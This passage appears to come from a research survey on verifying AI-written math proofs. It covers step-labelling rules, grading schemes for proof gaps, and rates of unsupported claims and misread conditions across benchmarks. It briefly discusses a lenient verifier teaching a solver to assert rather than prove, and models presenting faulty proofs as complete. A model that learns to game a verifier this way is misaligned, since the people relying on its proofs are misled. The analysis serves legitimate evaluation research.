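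If the problem asks for the sum of the real solutions, the right answer is 1, but a solver who doesn't check for extraneous solutions gets 1 − 2 = −1. Let p be the probability that a continuation from "x = 1 or x = −2" includes this check, and assume that the model writing the continuations makes no other mistakes. The step's expected score is then p. The step is correct, but it scores poorly if the model often omits the check.

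Suppose the next step is "So 1 and −2 are both solutions", and let q be the probability that a continuation goes back and corrects it. The expected score falls from p to q, and q is presumably small. Rollout labels can use this drop to locate an omission at the step that needed the missing check.

The choice in the last stage of the procedure affects how the false step is labelled. If q is 0.1 and N is 8, the average share of correct answers is 0.1, but the chance that at least one of the eight is correct is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 0.57. Under the "at least one" rule, the false step would therefore be marked good more often than not.

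"Clearly only 1 works" receives the same high score under either question. Pandit and colleagues criticise PRMs in general for measuring only whether a step *could* lead to a correct answer. This criticism applies to PRMs trained on rollout labels, but not to those trained on human labels of correctness. A missing justification affects a rollout label only if it changes how often the final answer is correct.

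### Schemes with more than two grades

Some graders record the type of fault instead of deciding whether the step counts as an error. The grading instructions in *Scaling Generative Verifiers* distinguish the "justification gap" described earlier from a "critical error", which breaks the logic of the proof. Whoever uses the grades can decide later how heavily to penalize each.

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite a proof as small self-contained modules and check each one. When the checking model rejects a module, it must classify what it found under one of the following three grades.

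- A *genuine gap* is a missing justification that only a substantive new argument could supply.
- An *acceptable elision* is a missing justification for a correct step that is obvious to an expert or needs no explanation.
- A *local repair* is a wrong justification for a step that is correct, or that a small change would correct.

"Clearly only 1 works" looks like an acceptable shortcut. If the solver had instead written "−2 fails because x + 3 would be negative," the reason would be wrong, since x + 3 would be 1. But −2 does fail, so only the reason would need correcting.

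A genuine gap is hard to construct in such a simple problem, since every missing piece can be supplied in a line or two. Research mathematics has better examples. One problem in the data that Barkallah and colleagues use is to determine whether a certain order-reversing map exists. The submitted proof includes the claim that the relevant relation is reversed "precisely" as required, but no calculation or argument to support it. The expert referees counted this as an error. The claim concerned the property that the problem was about, so accepting it would have meant accepting the answer without a proof.

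All three grades initially count against the module. A final model call, the calibrator, then decides which complaints identify errors in the original solution. It is told to ignore harmless terseness and routine omitted algebra but to reject an unjustified claim that is "load-bearing", meaning that the argument depends on it. The missing check in the square-root problem is both routine and load-bearing, so two careful graders could still disagree about whether it is an error.

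Barkallah and colleagues give more detailed instructions for research-level proofs. The verifier should first try to fill a gap itself. It should report an error if the argument depends on a false claim, or if the repair would need a substantive new idea, a nontrivial result or a definition that the paper lacks. A repair may not add an assumption to the theorem or weaken its conclusion. Several small gaps do not add up to an error.

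They are much stricter about cited theorems. The verifier has to find the theorem's exact statement, check each hypothesis, and report an error if it can't confirm them all. This makes sense because a reader can redo a routine calculation from what is on the page but may not notice that a theorem has been misquoted.

The grading instructions for *The Open Proof Corpus* make similar distinctions. Solvers may skip short computations but not long algebraic ones, and they may cite a theorem only if a grader can easily look it up.

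### How much should a reader have to fill in?

The main argument for strictness is that if truth were enough, a solver could prove any true theorem by writing that it clearly holds. Pandit and colleagues take their standard from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, where full credit requires each step to be correct and sufficiently supported.

If a verifier that accepts true but unsupported claims is used to reward a solver during training, the solver may learn to assert the hard parts of a proof instead of proving them. Such a verifier also has to determine which claims are true, which is difficult in exactly the cases where the missing argument is difficult.

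No proof in ordinary language states every step. Mathematicians cite known results and appeal to standard techniques, and Barkallah and colleagues designed their format to allow this. A verifier that flags every omitted line of algebra would make serious errors hard to find among the trivial complaints.

One of their experiments gives this worry some support. They told the calibrator to treat every complaint as a real error and only work out which original step it belonged to. On *Hard2Verify*, the full system then did worse than asking one model to grade the steps. The result doesn't isolate the effect of leniency, because the calibrator normally also removes errors introduced by the rewriting and adds errors the earlier checks missed.

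Strict labels can also mark sound mathematics as wrong. In one example from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, a proof used the standard fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the line of Lean code cited it in a form that the software library did not accept. They removed failures of this type from their corpus after an audit by another model found that most of the failed steps were mathematically sound.

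These arguments are partly about different gaps. Almost everyone would let a solution go from x + 3 = (x + 1)² to x + 3 = x² + 2x + 1 without a derivation, and would reject "clearly" in place of the central lemma of an olympiad proof. The cases in between are harder, and the purpose of the problem matters. Checking two candidate solutions to an equation is routine in a long proof, but in a school exercise on equations with square roots it may be the main thing the student is supposed to show, and a teacher could reasonably mark "Clearly only 1 works" as wrong.

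Someone who plants an error by deleting the check and keeping the answer 1 will record the solution as faulty, but an annotator who follows the lenient reading of the *ProcessBench* rule could label the same text correct. A verifier trained on such deletions would then lose points on the benchmark for flagging the omissions it was trained to flag.

### Does the rule explain a difference in scores?

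Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' verifier scored 8.1 points lower on *ProcessBench* than the same model trained on PRM800K, although it did better on their other four benchmarks. They suspect that most of the deficit comes from the difference in labelling rules, but say they have not tested this directly.

They reason that a verifier trained to flag the first unjustified step should flag true but unsupported steps that the *ProcessBench* annotators let pass. In a solution with a later error, that flag would come too early. They counted the flags that fell before the annotated error at three points in a training run.

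| Training updates completed | Early flags |
|---|---|
| 532 | 158 |
| 1,282 | 236 |
| 1,332 | 379 |

If the counts cover all 2,221 faulty solutions in *ProcessBench*, the share with an early flag rose from about 7% to 11% and then 17%.

Their explanation predicts the increase, but so do others. A verifier that was becoming too quick to reject steps in general would also flag more steps early, including fully justified ones. The training labels could contribute to this, because the audit found 13 of 30 "unjustified assumption" steps to be sound and gave the same result for steps labelled "invalid inequality bound". Some early flags could also be correct, if the annotators missed an error.

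The counts also come from a longer training run, not from the verifier in the 8.1-point comparison. The data changed during that run, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note that only the last two checkpoints share training data. The largest increase, from 236 to 379, came within 50 updates, just after training switched to the final, filtered corpus. The filtering had removed many labels that wrongly marked sound steps as errors, so it isn't obvious why early flags jumped then.

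The counts also exclude solutions that *ProcessBench* labels entirely correct. A stricter rule should produce extra flags there too, and these would lower the score directly. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also mention another possible cause of the deficit, which is that *ProcessBench* solutions resemble the short solutions in PRM800K, giving a verifier trained on PRM800K an advantage whatever the labelling rule.

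They say an audit of the early flags would settle the question. Reviewers would need to separate true but unsupported steps from sound steps and from errors the annotators had missed, and only the first group would support the conjecture. Someone could also relabel the same training proofs under the more lenient rule and retrain the verifier to find out how much of the 8.1 points the rule accounts for.

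## How often do models leave out justification or finish a proof too early?

Models often assert claims in a proof that they should have derived. Three groups of researchers have sorted the errors in model-written proofs by type, and all three found unsupported claims among the most common. Estimates vary more widely for proofs that stop early or lack a required part. These were 1% of one model's failures, but in another estimate they were among the four leading types of error.

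### Claims without support

Two Claude models, mostly Claude Sonnet 5, wrote the 4,264 incorrect proofs that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues collected. The model writing each proof had one attempt and never saw whether its Lean code ran. In a second call, a model read Lean's error messages and sorted the first error in each proof into one of ten classes. The largest class is the unjustified assumption, a claim that the preceding steps do not support. In one proof, for example, the model asserts without giving a reason that conjugating x by y leaves x unchanged, which is equivalent to xy = yx.

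Unjustified assumptions made up 21.3% of the incorrect proofs before filtering. The researchers then removed the 35.8% whose first failure seemed to come from the Lean code rather than the mathematics. If their other filters affected all classes equally, unjustified assumptions make up about a third of the remaining proofs.

However, many of these steps may not be errors, since Claude Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 to be sound in the audit described earlier. If that sample is representative, genuine unjustified assumptions made up about 12% of the proofs labelled incorrect before filtering. Because the sample is small, anything from 8% to 16% is plausible.

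The total number of incorrect proofs is also uncertain. In a separate audit of whole proofs, the same judge found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled "incorrect". If only 27 in every 47 were wrong, then 12% of the labelled proofs would be about 21% of the wrong ones, which is coincidentally the original figure. Both corrections depend on the same model's judgements, so these data support no estimate more precise than "around a fifth".

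*AdvancedMathBench* has more advanced material, with 245 proof problems from undergraduate courses, doctoral qualifying exams and similar sources. It assigns one error type to each failed proof from GPT-5.5, the best prover tested, and Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much weaker open model. The table lists the types that involve missing support or missing parts.

| Error type | GPT-5.5 | Intern-S2-Preview |
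|---|---|---|
| Leap: a nontrivial claim without adequate proof | 13 (13.8%) | 41 (23.2%) |
| Assumption: a condition that the problem does not grant | 10 (10.6%) | 16 (9.0%) |
| Theorem used without checking or meeting its conditions | 2 (2.1%) | 1 (0.6%) |
| Incomplete argument | 1 (1.1%) | 10 (5.6%) |
| All failures, including other types | 94 | 177 |

In one unjustified leap, a model assumed that an invariant subspace is the direct sum of its intersections with the eigenspaces. This is true whenever the linear map is diagonalizable, but it needs a proof. In another example, a model assumed that a subspace was finite-dimensional, although the problem did not say so. A proof with this added assumption can be correct for every finite-dimensional subspace and still leave the general statement unproved.

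Unjustified leaps were the weaker model's most common error type. GPT-5.5's proofs more often addressed the wrong claim, for instance by declaring a true statement false. Only one of its 94 failures was a computational error, so a set of planted miscalculations would represent very few of them.

These counts depend on an automatic verifier that checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check. On held-out proofs with expert labels, the verifier rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones but accepted only 79.4% of the valid ones. If the same rates apply to GPT-5.5, and the 94 failures come from one attempt at each of the 245 problems, then about 177 of its proofs were valid and the verifier wrongly rejected about 37 of them, more than a third of the 94 failures.

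The real number is probably smaller, because the researchers chose the held-out proofs partly for being hard to judge. But the verifier is instructed to accept a claim only if the proof adequately justifies it, and to judge gaps conservatively. Its mistaken rejections may therefore be concentrated among proofs with small omissions, which would inflate the count of leaps in particular. The researchers also don't report who assigned the error types.

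*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 200 proof problems each, ranging from junior high school to undergraduate level. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the proofs and could assign several error types to the same one. The accuracy figures imply that it rejected 1,418 of the 2,000 proofs. All ten models failed mostly in the same four ways.

- A *logic violation* is a deduction that breaks a logical or algebraic rule.
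- A *hidden assumption* is the use of a theorem or operation whose conditions the proof has not established, such as differentiating a function known only to be continuous.
- A *vague argument* relies on intuition, a diagram or the word "obvious".
- An *incomplete proof* omits an essential component or breaks off.

Three of these four concern missing support or missing parts. The example of a vague argument is the claim that a series obviously converges because its terms get smaller. The claim is also false, since the terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … get smaller but the sum grows without limit.

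Stronger models seem to leave fewer leaps. Leaps made up a smaller share of GPT-5.5's failures than of the weaker model's. Guo and colleagues found that vague arguments made up a smaller share of failures for the two Gemini models, which were also the most accurate provers in their study. The Gemini result is less secure because one of those two models was also the judge. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, a collection of human-graded proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged its own proofs less accurately than those of three other models.

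### Proofs that lack a part or stop too early

In *AdvancedMathBench*, incomplete arguments account for one of GPT-5.5's failures and ten of the weaker model's. An expert in the same project annotated a model's incomplete proof that, of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The model showed that a shortest curve would need constant curvature and must therefore be a circle, but it never showed that a shortest curve exists.

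That omission is serious, because the same reasoning would "prove" that 1 is the largest whole number: every whole number above 1 has a larger square, so only 1 could be the largest. The expert marked the final step of the circle proof as a fatal error, although its conclusion is a famous theorem. The only fault the expert found in the earlier steps was a minor problem with a sign convention.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have a class for a missing case or side condition. They don't state its exact share, but it must be below 11.3% of the unfiltered errors, the share of the second-largest mathematical class. They have no class for a proof that simply stops, so they had to put the ones in their data, including the earlier example that ends by defining a sum, in other classes.

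Recording only the first error in each proof also understates how often models fail to finish, because an early ending is recorded only if every step before it passed. For example, a proof with an unsupported claim at step 5 that breaks off at step 19, before reaching its conclusion, counts only as an unjustified assumption.

Guo and colleagues list incomplete proofs among their four leading types, but their category is broad. It includes clear omissions, such as a proof by induction that states the hypothesis but never shows that one case implies the next, or a proof that a condition is sufficient when the problem also asks whether it is necessary. But their judge also marked some proofs incomplete for relying on a nontrivial theorem without proving it, even when the model had used the theorem correctly. Human graders accepted some of these proofs, so the category combines real omissions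 with disagreements about what a solver may cite.

None of the three studies separately counts incomplete proofs whose written steps are all correct. Their figures therefore can't show how often a verifier could judge each step correctly and still accept an unfinished proof.

### Does the model lack the argument, or only leave it out?

A solver may leave a gap because the missing argument seemed too obvious to write down, or because the solver had none. Deleting a step from a correct proof imitates the first kind of gap more closely than the second. If most natural gaps were of the first kind, asking the solver for more detail should remove them.

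The *AdvancedMathBench* prompt told the models to explain every step, not to skip computations, and to say so if they were unsure how to prove something. The leaps in the table remained despite these instructions. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many leaps the instructions prevented.

Guo and colleagues compared the effects of different prompts by retesting three models. One prompt required complete rigour and a proof of any nontrivial theorem the model used, and ruled out appeals to the "obvious". A second told the model to write a draft, check the logic of each step and correct any mistakes. A third combined the two. The table gives the percentage of proofs the judge accepted.

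| Model | Original prompt | Demand for rigour | Check each step | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro | 24.5 | 28.0 | 24.0 | 29.0 |
| o4-mini | 21.0 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 37.0 | 32.5 | 36.0 | 37.5 |

Asking for rigour helped one model, made almost no difference to another and may have hurt the third. With one attempt at each of 200 problems, differences of three or four points could easily be due to chance. The results are still evidence against the idea that these models had sound arguments for most of the proofs they failed and just wrote them up too briefly.

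These results don't show that the number of gaps stayed the same. The table records only whether a whole proof was acceptable, so a model could have filled its gaps and failed for some other reason. The rigour prompt made this more likely by asking for proofs of theorems the model could otherwise have cited, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

Models also rarely write that they cannot solve a problem. *The Open Proof Corpus* examined more than 1,700 incorrect solutions and found such a statement in only 114, of which OpenAI's o3 wrote 109. The other incorrect solutions, more than nine in ten, presented a faulty proof as complete. The models may not have detected some of these errors, so the figure doesn't measure how often they knowingly hide a gap.

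Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues give an example in which the model identified the gap in its own proof. The theorem requires a number n that is larger than an arbitrary bound N and has a certain divisibility property. The model tries n = 1, writes that 1 need not be greater than N and that this is the weak point of the construction, then goes on to check the divisibility. No added argument could justify this choice, because 1 cannot exceed every possible bound. An editor could not create this failure by deleting a step from a correct proof, since a correct proof would have used a different n.

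### Problems with a short answer

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, an early study of step-by-step reasoning, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) read 50 solutions in which Google's LaMDA model gave the wrong answer to a grade-school word problem. They classified the reasoning in 22% of these solutions as correct except for one missing step.

In problems like these, a missing step usually changes the answer. Suppose a problem asks how much money someone with 10 dollars has left after buying three pens at 2 dollars each. A solver who stops at 3 × 2 = 6 has left out the subtraction, and comparing 6 with the correct answer, 4, exposes the omission. Wei and colleagues also read 50 solutions with correct answers and found faulty reasoning in only two, so for that model and those problems, a correct answer was good evidence of correct reasoning.

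Correct final answers are less reliable evidence of valid proofs on harder problems. *The Open Proof Corpus* includes 112 problems from recent competitions that ask only for a final answer. Human judges decided whether the reasoning behind the correct answers amounted to a valid proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar scores on final answers alone, but requiring a valid proof reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Invalid proofs were more common on the harder problems.

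The judges recorded a verdict and a written reason for each proof but did not classify the errors, so these reductions cover every kind of faulty reasoning. Each reduction is therefore an upper limit on how much of that model's score came from correct answers whose only fault was an omission or a leap. For o3, the limit is high enough that such answers could be common.

A solver can get the right answer to a short-answer competition problem without a proof, for example by noticing a pattern in small cases or assuming that the most symmetric arrangement is the best one. When the task is to prove a statement, the conclusion is already given, so reaching it doesn't show whether the argument is valid.

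### Why the shares cannot be pooled

The rates from these studies cannot simply be averaged, because the studies use the same words for different failures and different words for the same one. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues define an unjustified assumption as any claim that the earlier steps do not support. *AdvancedMathBench* uses the term for a condition the model adds to the problem, and calls unsupported claims leaps. "Clearly only 1 works", from the square-root example, would most naturally be an unjustified assumption under the first scheme, a leap under the second, and probably a vague argument under Guo and colleagues' scheme.

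The two categories in *AdvancedMathBench* together account for 24% of GPT-5.5's failures and 32% of the weaker model's. Their closeness to the 21% and the estimated one-third for the Claude proofs means little, because the Claude data puts inequalities stated without justification in a separate class.

Categories also overlap within a single scheme. Guo and colleagues give the example of a solver who is asked to prove that A holds if and only if B does, but proves only one direction. They list this as a transformation error, which means replacing the problem with an easier one, but it also fits their definition of an incomplete proof. Their judge could assign both labels. If a classifier could assign only one, its choice would raise that category's share and lower the other's.

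Changing the judge can alter the results even when the proofs stay the same. Guo and colleagues repeated their evaluation with two other models as judges. The totals below are calculated from the accuracy figures in their paper.

| Judge | Proofs rejected, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,418 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 1,154 |
| Doubao-1.6-thinking-pro | 989 |

The strictest judge rejected 429 more proofs than the most lenient one. If the disputed proofs mostly contain small gaps, the choice of judge affects the share of omissions far more than the share of false statements. The researchers prefer Gemini's verdicts because those verdicts agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 240 proofs, with a correlation of 0.88. But that comparison covered only whether a proof was correct, so it does not confirm the error types.

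Human judges disagree as well, though less often. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives p of about 5%. Most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. Instructions about acceptable omissions played a smaller part, perhaps because the researchers had spent a pilot phase clarifying them.

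Harder problems generally need more justification, so there is more to leave out. Among the failures that Guo and colleagues analysed, vague arguments and incomplete proofs became more common as difficulty rose, while hidden assumptions became slightly less common. About 93% of the incorrect Claude proofs were for problems from a single source, from which the researchers had deliberately chosen problems rated as hard. The same models could produce different shares of each type of error on a different mix of problems.

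Finally, one type of error can make up a larger share of failures even when it occurs less often. In *AdvancedMathBench*, choosing the wrong goal or misreading the problem accounts for 48 of the weaker model's failures (27%) and 41 of GPT-5.5's (44%). The share is higher for GPT-5.5 because it made far fewer errors of other kinds, including leaps.

To get a more comparable estimate, people would need to apply one set of definitions to proofs by several models and record every error in each proof, including a missing ending. *The Open Proof Corpus* would be a good place to start. Its judges rejected more than half of its 5,062 proofs and explained why in writing, so researchers could classify many of the errors from those comments without regrading the proofs.

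## How often do models misread a problem or drop its conditions?

In a hand count, 11% to 20% of one model's wrong answers involved misreading the problem. In a larger, automated count of 15 models, misreadings made up 21% to 35% of the recorded errors for five of them. Both counts covered short-answer problems and models released in 2024 or earlier. In more recent work on models that translate problems into formal language, the models tested caught fewer natural misreadings than planted ones.

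### Four ways to solve the wrong problem

Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, discuss a puzzle about finding the smallest number of eggs, at least 200, with one left over whether they are packed in containers of 12 or 13. The number must be 1 more than a multiple of 156, so the candidates are 1, 157, 313 and so on, and the answer is 313. A model answered 157 because it ignored the minimum of 200.

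A solver can misread a problem by adding a condition. For example, two sides of a triangle are 5 and 12, and the task is to find the shortest possible whole-number length of the third side. That side must be longer than 7, so the answer is 8. A solver who assumes that the triangle has a right angle will get 13.

| Case | What the solver does | Answer | Where the answer would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
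| Ignoring a condition | forgets "at least 200" | 157 | the egg puzzle without a minimum, leaving aside a single egg |
| Adding a condition | assumes a right angle | 13 | the triangle problem for right triangles |
| Misinterpreting a condition | reads "one egg left over" as "one space left empty" | 311 | the egg puzzle with that wording |
| Answering a different question | reports the number of full containers of 12 | 26 | "How many containers of 12 can the friend fill?" |

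In each case, the later steps can follow validly from the problem as the solver read it. If the solver never states the misreading, the solution may contain no faulty step, as in the earlier example with the word "negative".

Ignoring a condition and adding one have opposite effects. Let S be the set of values that meet the problem's conditions, and S′ the set that meet the conditions as the solver reads them. If the solver ignores a condition, S′ contains all of S and perhaps more, so the answer may include wrong values (a failure of correctness, in the terms used earlier). If the solver adds a condition, S′ lies inside S, so the answer may leave out right values (a failure of completeness).

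Substituting the answer into the original problem can therefore expose an ignored condition, since 157 is less than 200. It doesn't expose the added right angle, because sides of 5, 12 and 13 do form a triangle. That answer is wrong because a shorter third side is possible.

In a proof, by contrast, ignoring one of the theorem's assumptions does harm only if it leads to a false or unsupported step. If every step is valid without the assumption, the proof establishes a stronger theorem, which implies the original. But adding an assumption can do harm even if every step is valid, as in the earlier proof that assumed a finite-dimensional subspace.

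### Counts from wrong answers

Yoshida and colleagues examined 583 problems from the MATH benchmark's 5,000-problem test set that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, answered incorrectly. MATH ranges from secondary school to early undergraduate level. They classified the errors by hand because earlier studies had found language models unreliable at this task. The table lists the classes closest to the four cases, with two kinds of calculation error for comparison.

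| Error class | Problems | Share of the 583 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a condition in the problem | 53 | 9.1% |
| Introducing a condition that is not in the problem | 31 | 5.3% |
| Misinterpreting a condition | 27 | 4.6% |
| Misinterpreting a range, quantity or comparison | 5 | 0.9% |
| Wrong numerical calculation | 61 | 10.5% |
| Wrong algebraic manipulation | 39 | 6.7% |

Ignored conditions were almost as common as wrong numerical calculations. The first four classes have 116 entries in total, but a problem could belong to several classes. The researchers assigned 634 labels to the 583 problems, so at most 51 of those entries can be repeats. Between 65 and 116 problems therefore involved at least one such misreading, which is 11% to 20% of the 583 but only about 1% to 2% of the whole test set.

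Another 69 problems involved misread figures, tables or graphs. Whether to count these depends on whether a figure is part of the problem's text or a separate source of information. Including them raises the range to 23–32% of the failures.

The classification has no separate class for answering a different question. The closest is "transcription mistakes", with 37 problems in which the model reached the right conclusion but gave another value as its final answer. In some of these the model may have answered a different question, and in others it may have miscopied its conclusion.

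In the largest class, with 77 problems, the model applied a theorem whose requirements it had not met, or mishandled the theorem's conclusion. This error differs from dropping a condition of the problem, but dropping a condition can lead to it. For example, a solver might forget that a number need not be an integer and then use a theorem about integers.

Every solution in this sample has a wrong final answer, so the count leaves out solutions in which a model ignored a condition but still reached the right answer.

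In a much larger study, *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 304,865 wrong solutions by 15 models to problems from four datasets, including MATH and the grade-school collection GSM8K. GPT-4o, given the correct answer, described the errors in each solution. A clustering program then grouped similar descriptions into 39 types. The table gives results for five of the models as percentages of each model's recorded errors. The column for misinterpreted conditions combines two types, wrong assumptions and wrong equations.

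| Model | Requirements misunderstood | Constraints not properly considered | Conditions misinterpreted | Wrong question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 4.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.3 | 6.9 | 10.6 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.9 | 6.2 | 11.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 8.6 | 9.4 | 11.0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.6 | 7.0 | 12.1 | 2.8 |

Despite the zeros, GPT-4o may sometimes have answered a different question from the one asked. "Misunderstanding of problem requirements" is a broad type that could easily include such solutions, and the boundaries between types depend on how GPT-4o worded its descriptions. The total for each model is safer to use, and it ranges from 21% for o1-mini to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B.

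These are shares of errors, whereas the figures for Llama-3.3 are shares of failed problems. The counts for all 15 models add up to about 1.4 million errors, or more than four per solution. Misunderstood requirements make up only 12% of that total, but they appear in 56% of the solutions if GPT-4o reported them at most once per solution. That share is far higher than in the hand count. The two counts cover different models and problems, but GPT-4o may also have added "misunderstood the problem" too readily to lists of other errors.

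The larger study does allow comparisons between models, because the same classifier processed all the solutions. Misunderstood requirements fell from 11.9% of errors for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 4.8% for o1-mini, while neglected constraints rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.2%. Stronger models made fewer errors overall, so a stable share still means fewer misreadings, but it also means that misreading doesn't disappear before other errors do. The *AdvancedMathBench* results described earlier suggest the same.

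### A benchmark where misreading was rare

An older result seems to contradict these counts. *MM-MATH* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tested models of that period on middle-school problems with diagrams. Misunderstood text caused less than 2% of the errors in all nine models whose errors it classified. In one example, the problem gave BF = BC, but the model used BF = ½BC.

The method explains some of the difference. GPT-4V compared each solution with a reference solution, picked out the first error and assigned it to one of four types. A solution that misread the diagram first and the text later would count only once, as a diagram error. The researchers estimate that GPT-4V failed to identify about 9% of errors correctly, so the true share for a small category could easily be several times the reported one.

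The more important reason is that these problems state many of their conditions in the diagram, and misreading the diagram accounted for more than half of all errors. A model that takes intersecting lines to be parallel has misinterpreted a condition as much as one that misreads a sentence. The result shows that the models handled the text better than the diagrams, but it is not evidence that they usually understood the problem.

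### Familiar problems and unfamiliar wording

A model may misread a problem because it resembles one the model has often seen. To test this, researchers can change one condition of a familiar problem so that the answer changes, then count how often a model gives the old answer. If the minimum in the egg puzzle became 400, the right answer would be 469. A model that solved the original puzzle but still gave the original answer, 313, to the new version would probably be solving the familiar problem. Some other wrong answer, such as 470, would suggest a miscalculation.

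Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) report in *Syntactic Blind Spots* that models in earlier studies sometimes ignored altered constraints and gave answers that fit the original wording. Their own experiment keeps the conditions and changes the phrasing. They tested five small open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on four collections of word problems. For every problem a model got wrong, they found a grammatically similar problem it had solved, and asked a language model to rewrite the failed problem in the solved problem's form without changing its meaning.

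On GSM8K, the rewriting let each model solve between 13% and 32% of the problems it had previously failed. LLaMA-8B answered 103 more problems correctly, which raised its score from 75.4% to 83.3%. The rewriting was meant to preserve the numbers and relationships, so the models could apparently do the mathematics in these problems but failed to extract it from the original wording.

The recovery rate is probably too high as an estimate of misreading. A model may solve a failed problem on a second attempt by chance, and the new scores add the recovered answers to the old ones without checking whether rewriting would turn correct answers into wrong ones. The language model that rewrites the problem may also do some of the solver's work. In one example, it replaced an opening about Luke spending time at the beach with a direct statement that he builds a sandcastle with four levels. The experiment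 also can't show whether a model would recognise a changed condition, because no condition changes.

### What could reveal a misreading

There are three places to look for a mismatch between a solution and its problem.

- The solution may restate the problem differently. "One space is left empty" does not match "one egg is left over".
- The conditions that the solution uses may differ from those in the problem. The answer 157 never relies on the minimum of 200, and the answer 13 relies on a right angle that the problem doesn't mention.
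- The final answer may refer to the wrong quantity, such as containers instead of eggs.

*RCOT*, described earlier, makes comparisons of this kind. The second comparison needs the most judgement. If the egg puzzle said "at least 100", a solver could ignore this condition and still get the right answer, 157, so an unused condition is only a reason to look more closely. An extra assumption may also be harmless if the solver could have derived it from the problem.

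The solver can make the comparison too. Yoshida and colleagues wrote a prompt with five questions for a model to consider at each step, including whether it had extracted every condition and whether it had introduced any assumption not stated in the problem. With this prompt, the model that had answered 157 now answered 313. They then tested the prompt on 4,300 MATH problems, averaging over ten runs. The table gives the number of answers scored as wrong.

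| Model | Ordinary prompt | Two general questions | Five specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 1,111 | 1,102 | 1,079 |
| Qwen3-32B | 692 | 474 | 443 |
| gemma-2-27b-it | 2,058 | 2,067 | 2,022 |

The two general questions were whether each step was logically valid and whether the model had understood the problem and its conditions. They produced most of the improvement for Qwen3-32B. The other two models gained little from either version.

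It isn't clear how much of the gain came from fewer misreadings. The researchers did not classify the errors that remained, and three of the five questions concern theorems or the validity of steps as well as the problem's conditions. They also scored answers by exact match, which counts 1 − √2 as wrong if the answer key has −√2 + 1. A prompt could therefore improve the score by changing how a model writes its answers.

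Sun, Yin and colleagues tested the effect of adding warnings about errors common on related problems, using 500 samples for each error type. Accuracy fell from 55.2% to 53.8% on samples with misunderstood requirements and rose from 68.3% to 72.0% on those with neglected constraints. Warnings helped much more with a specific procedure such as finding a least common multiple, where accuracy rose from 65.7% to 80.2%. A warning can remind a model how to do a calculation, but a model that has misunderstood the problem may treat the instructions as already followed.

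### Misreadings in formal translations

With an ordinary solution, researchers have to infer how the model read the problem. Translating the problem into the formal language Lean makes that reading explicit, but Lean can't check that the translation matches the original.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, planted errors in such translations. They started with 17,825 correct pairs of a mathematical statement in ordinary language and its Lean version. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the Lean versions to introduce errors from 28 categories. Removing the versions that did not compile left 56,673 examples. Claude Sonnet 4 then classified the errors again without relying on the intended category, and 52,521 examples passed this check.

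Several categories cover variable constraints and premises that are missing, redundant or incorrect, which correspond to the cases above of ignoring, adding or misinterpreting a condition. A separate category covers errors in the conclusion, where the Lean version states the wrong thing to prove. Each planted error changes only the translation, not the original statement, so an editor can plant a dropped condition by deleting a premise from the translation.

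Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on examples of this kind to produce FormalRx-8B. They tested it on 7,030 held-out examples with planted errors and on two collections of natural mistranslations, ConsistencyCheck and EPLA. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.881 on the planted errors, 0.596 on ConsistencyCheck and 0.502 on EPLA.

These scores are hard to compare because the test sets contain different proportions of errors. About three-quarters of the translations in the planted set are wrong, so a detector that rejected everything would have an F1 of 0.86. On ConsistencyCheck, where about a third are wrong, the same detector would score 0.50. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on these proportions. The table gives it as a percentage, calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

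| Test set | Wrong translations that FormalRx-8B caught | Correct translations that it accepted | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy of Qwen3-8B before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 84% | 82% | 83 | 61 |
| ConsistencyCheck | 65% | 73% | 69 | 66 |
| EPLA | 49% | 79% | 64 | 64 |

Training raised balanced accuracy by about 22 points on planted errors, but by only 3 points on one natural set and not at all on the other. The same training raised the accuracy of a smaller version, with 1.7 billion parameters, by nearly 30 points on planted errors and about 10 on each natural set. Some of the benefit carried over to natural errors, but most of it was limited to errors made in the same way as the training data.

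The natural sets also seem inherently harder. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wasn't trained on these planted examples, caught 85% of the planted errors but only 49% of the errors in ConsistencyCheck and 30% of those in EPLA. Some of this difference may come from the labels, since Wang and colleagues report known quality problems in the data behind EPLA. They also note that neither natural set records the type of error, so we can't tell whether dropped conditions were harder to catch than other mistranslations.

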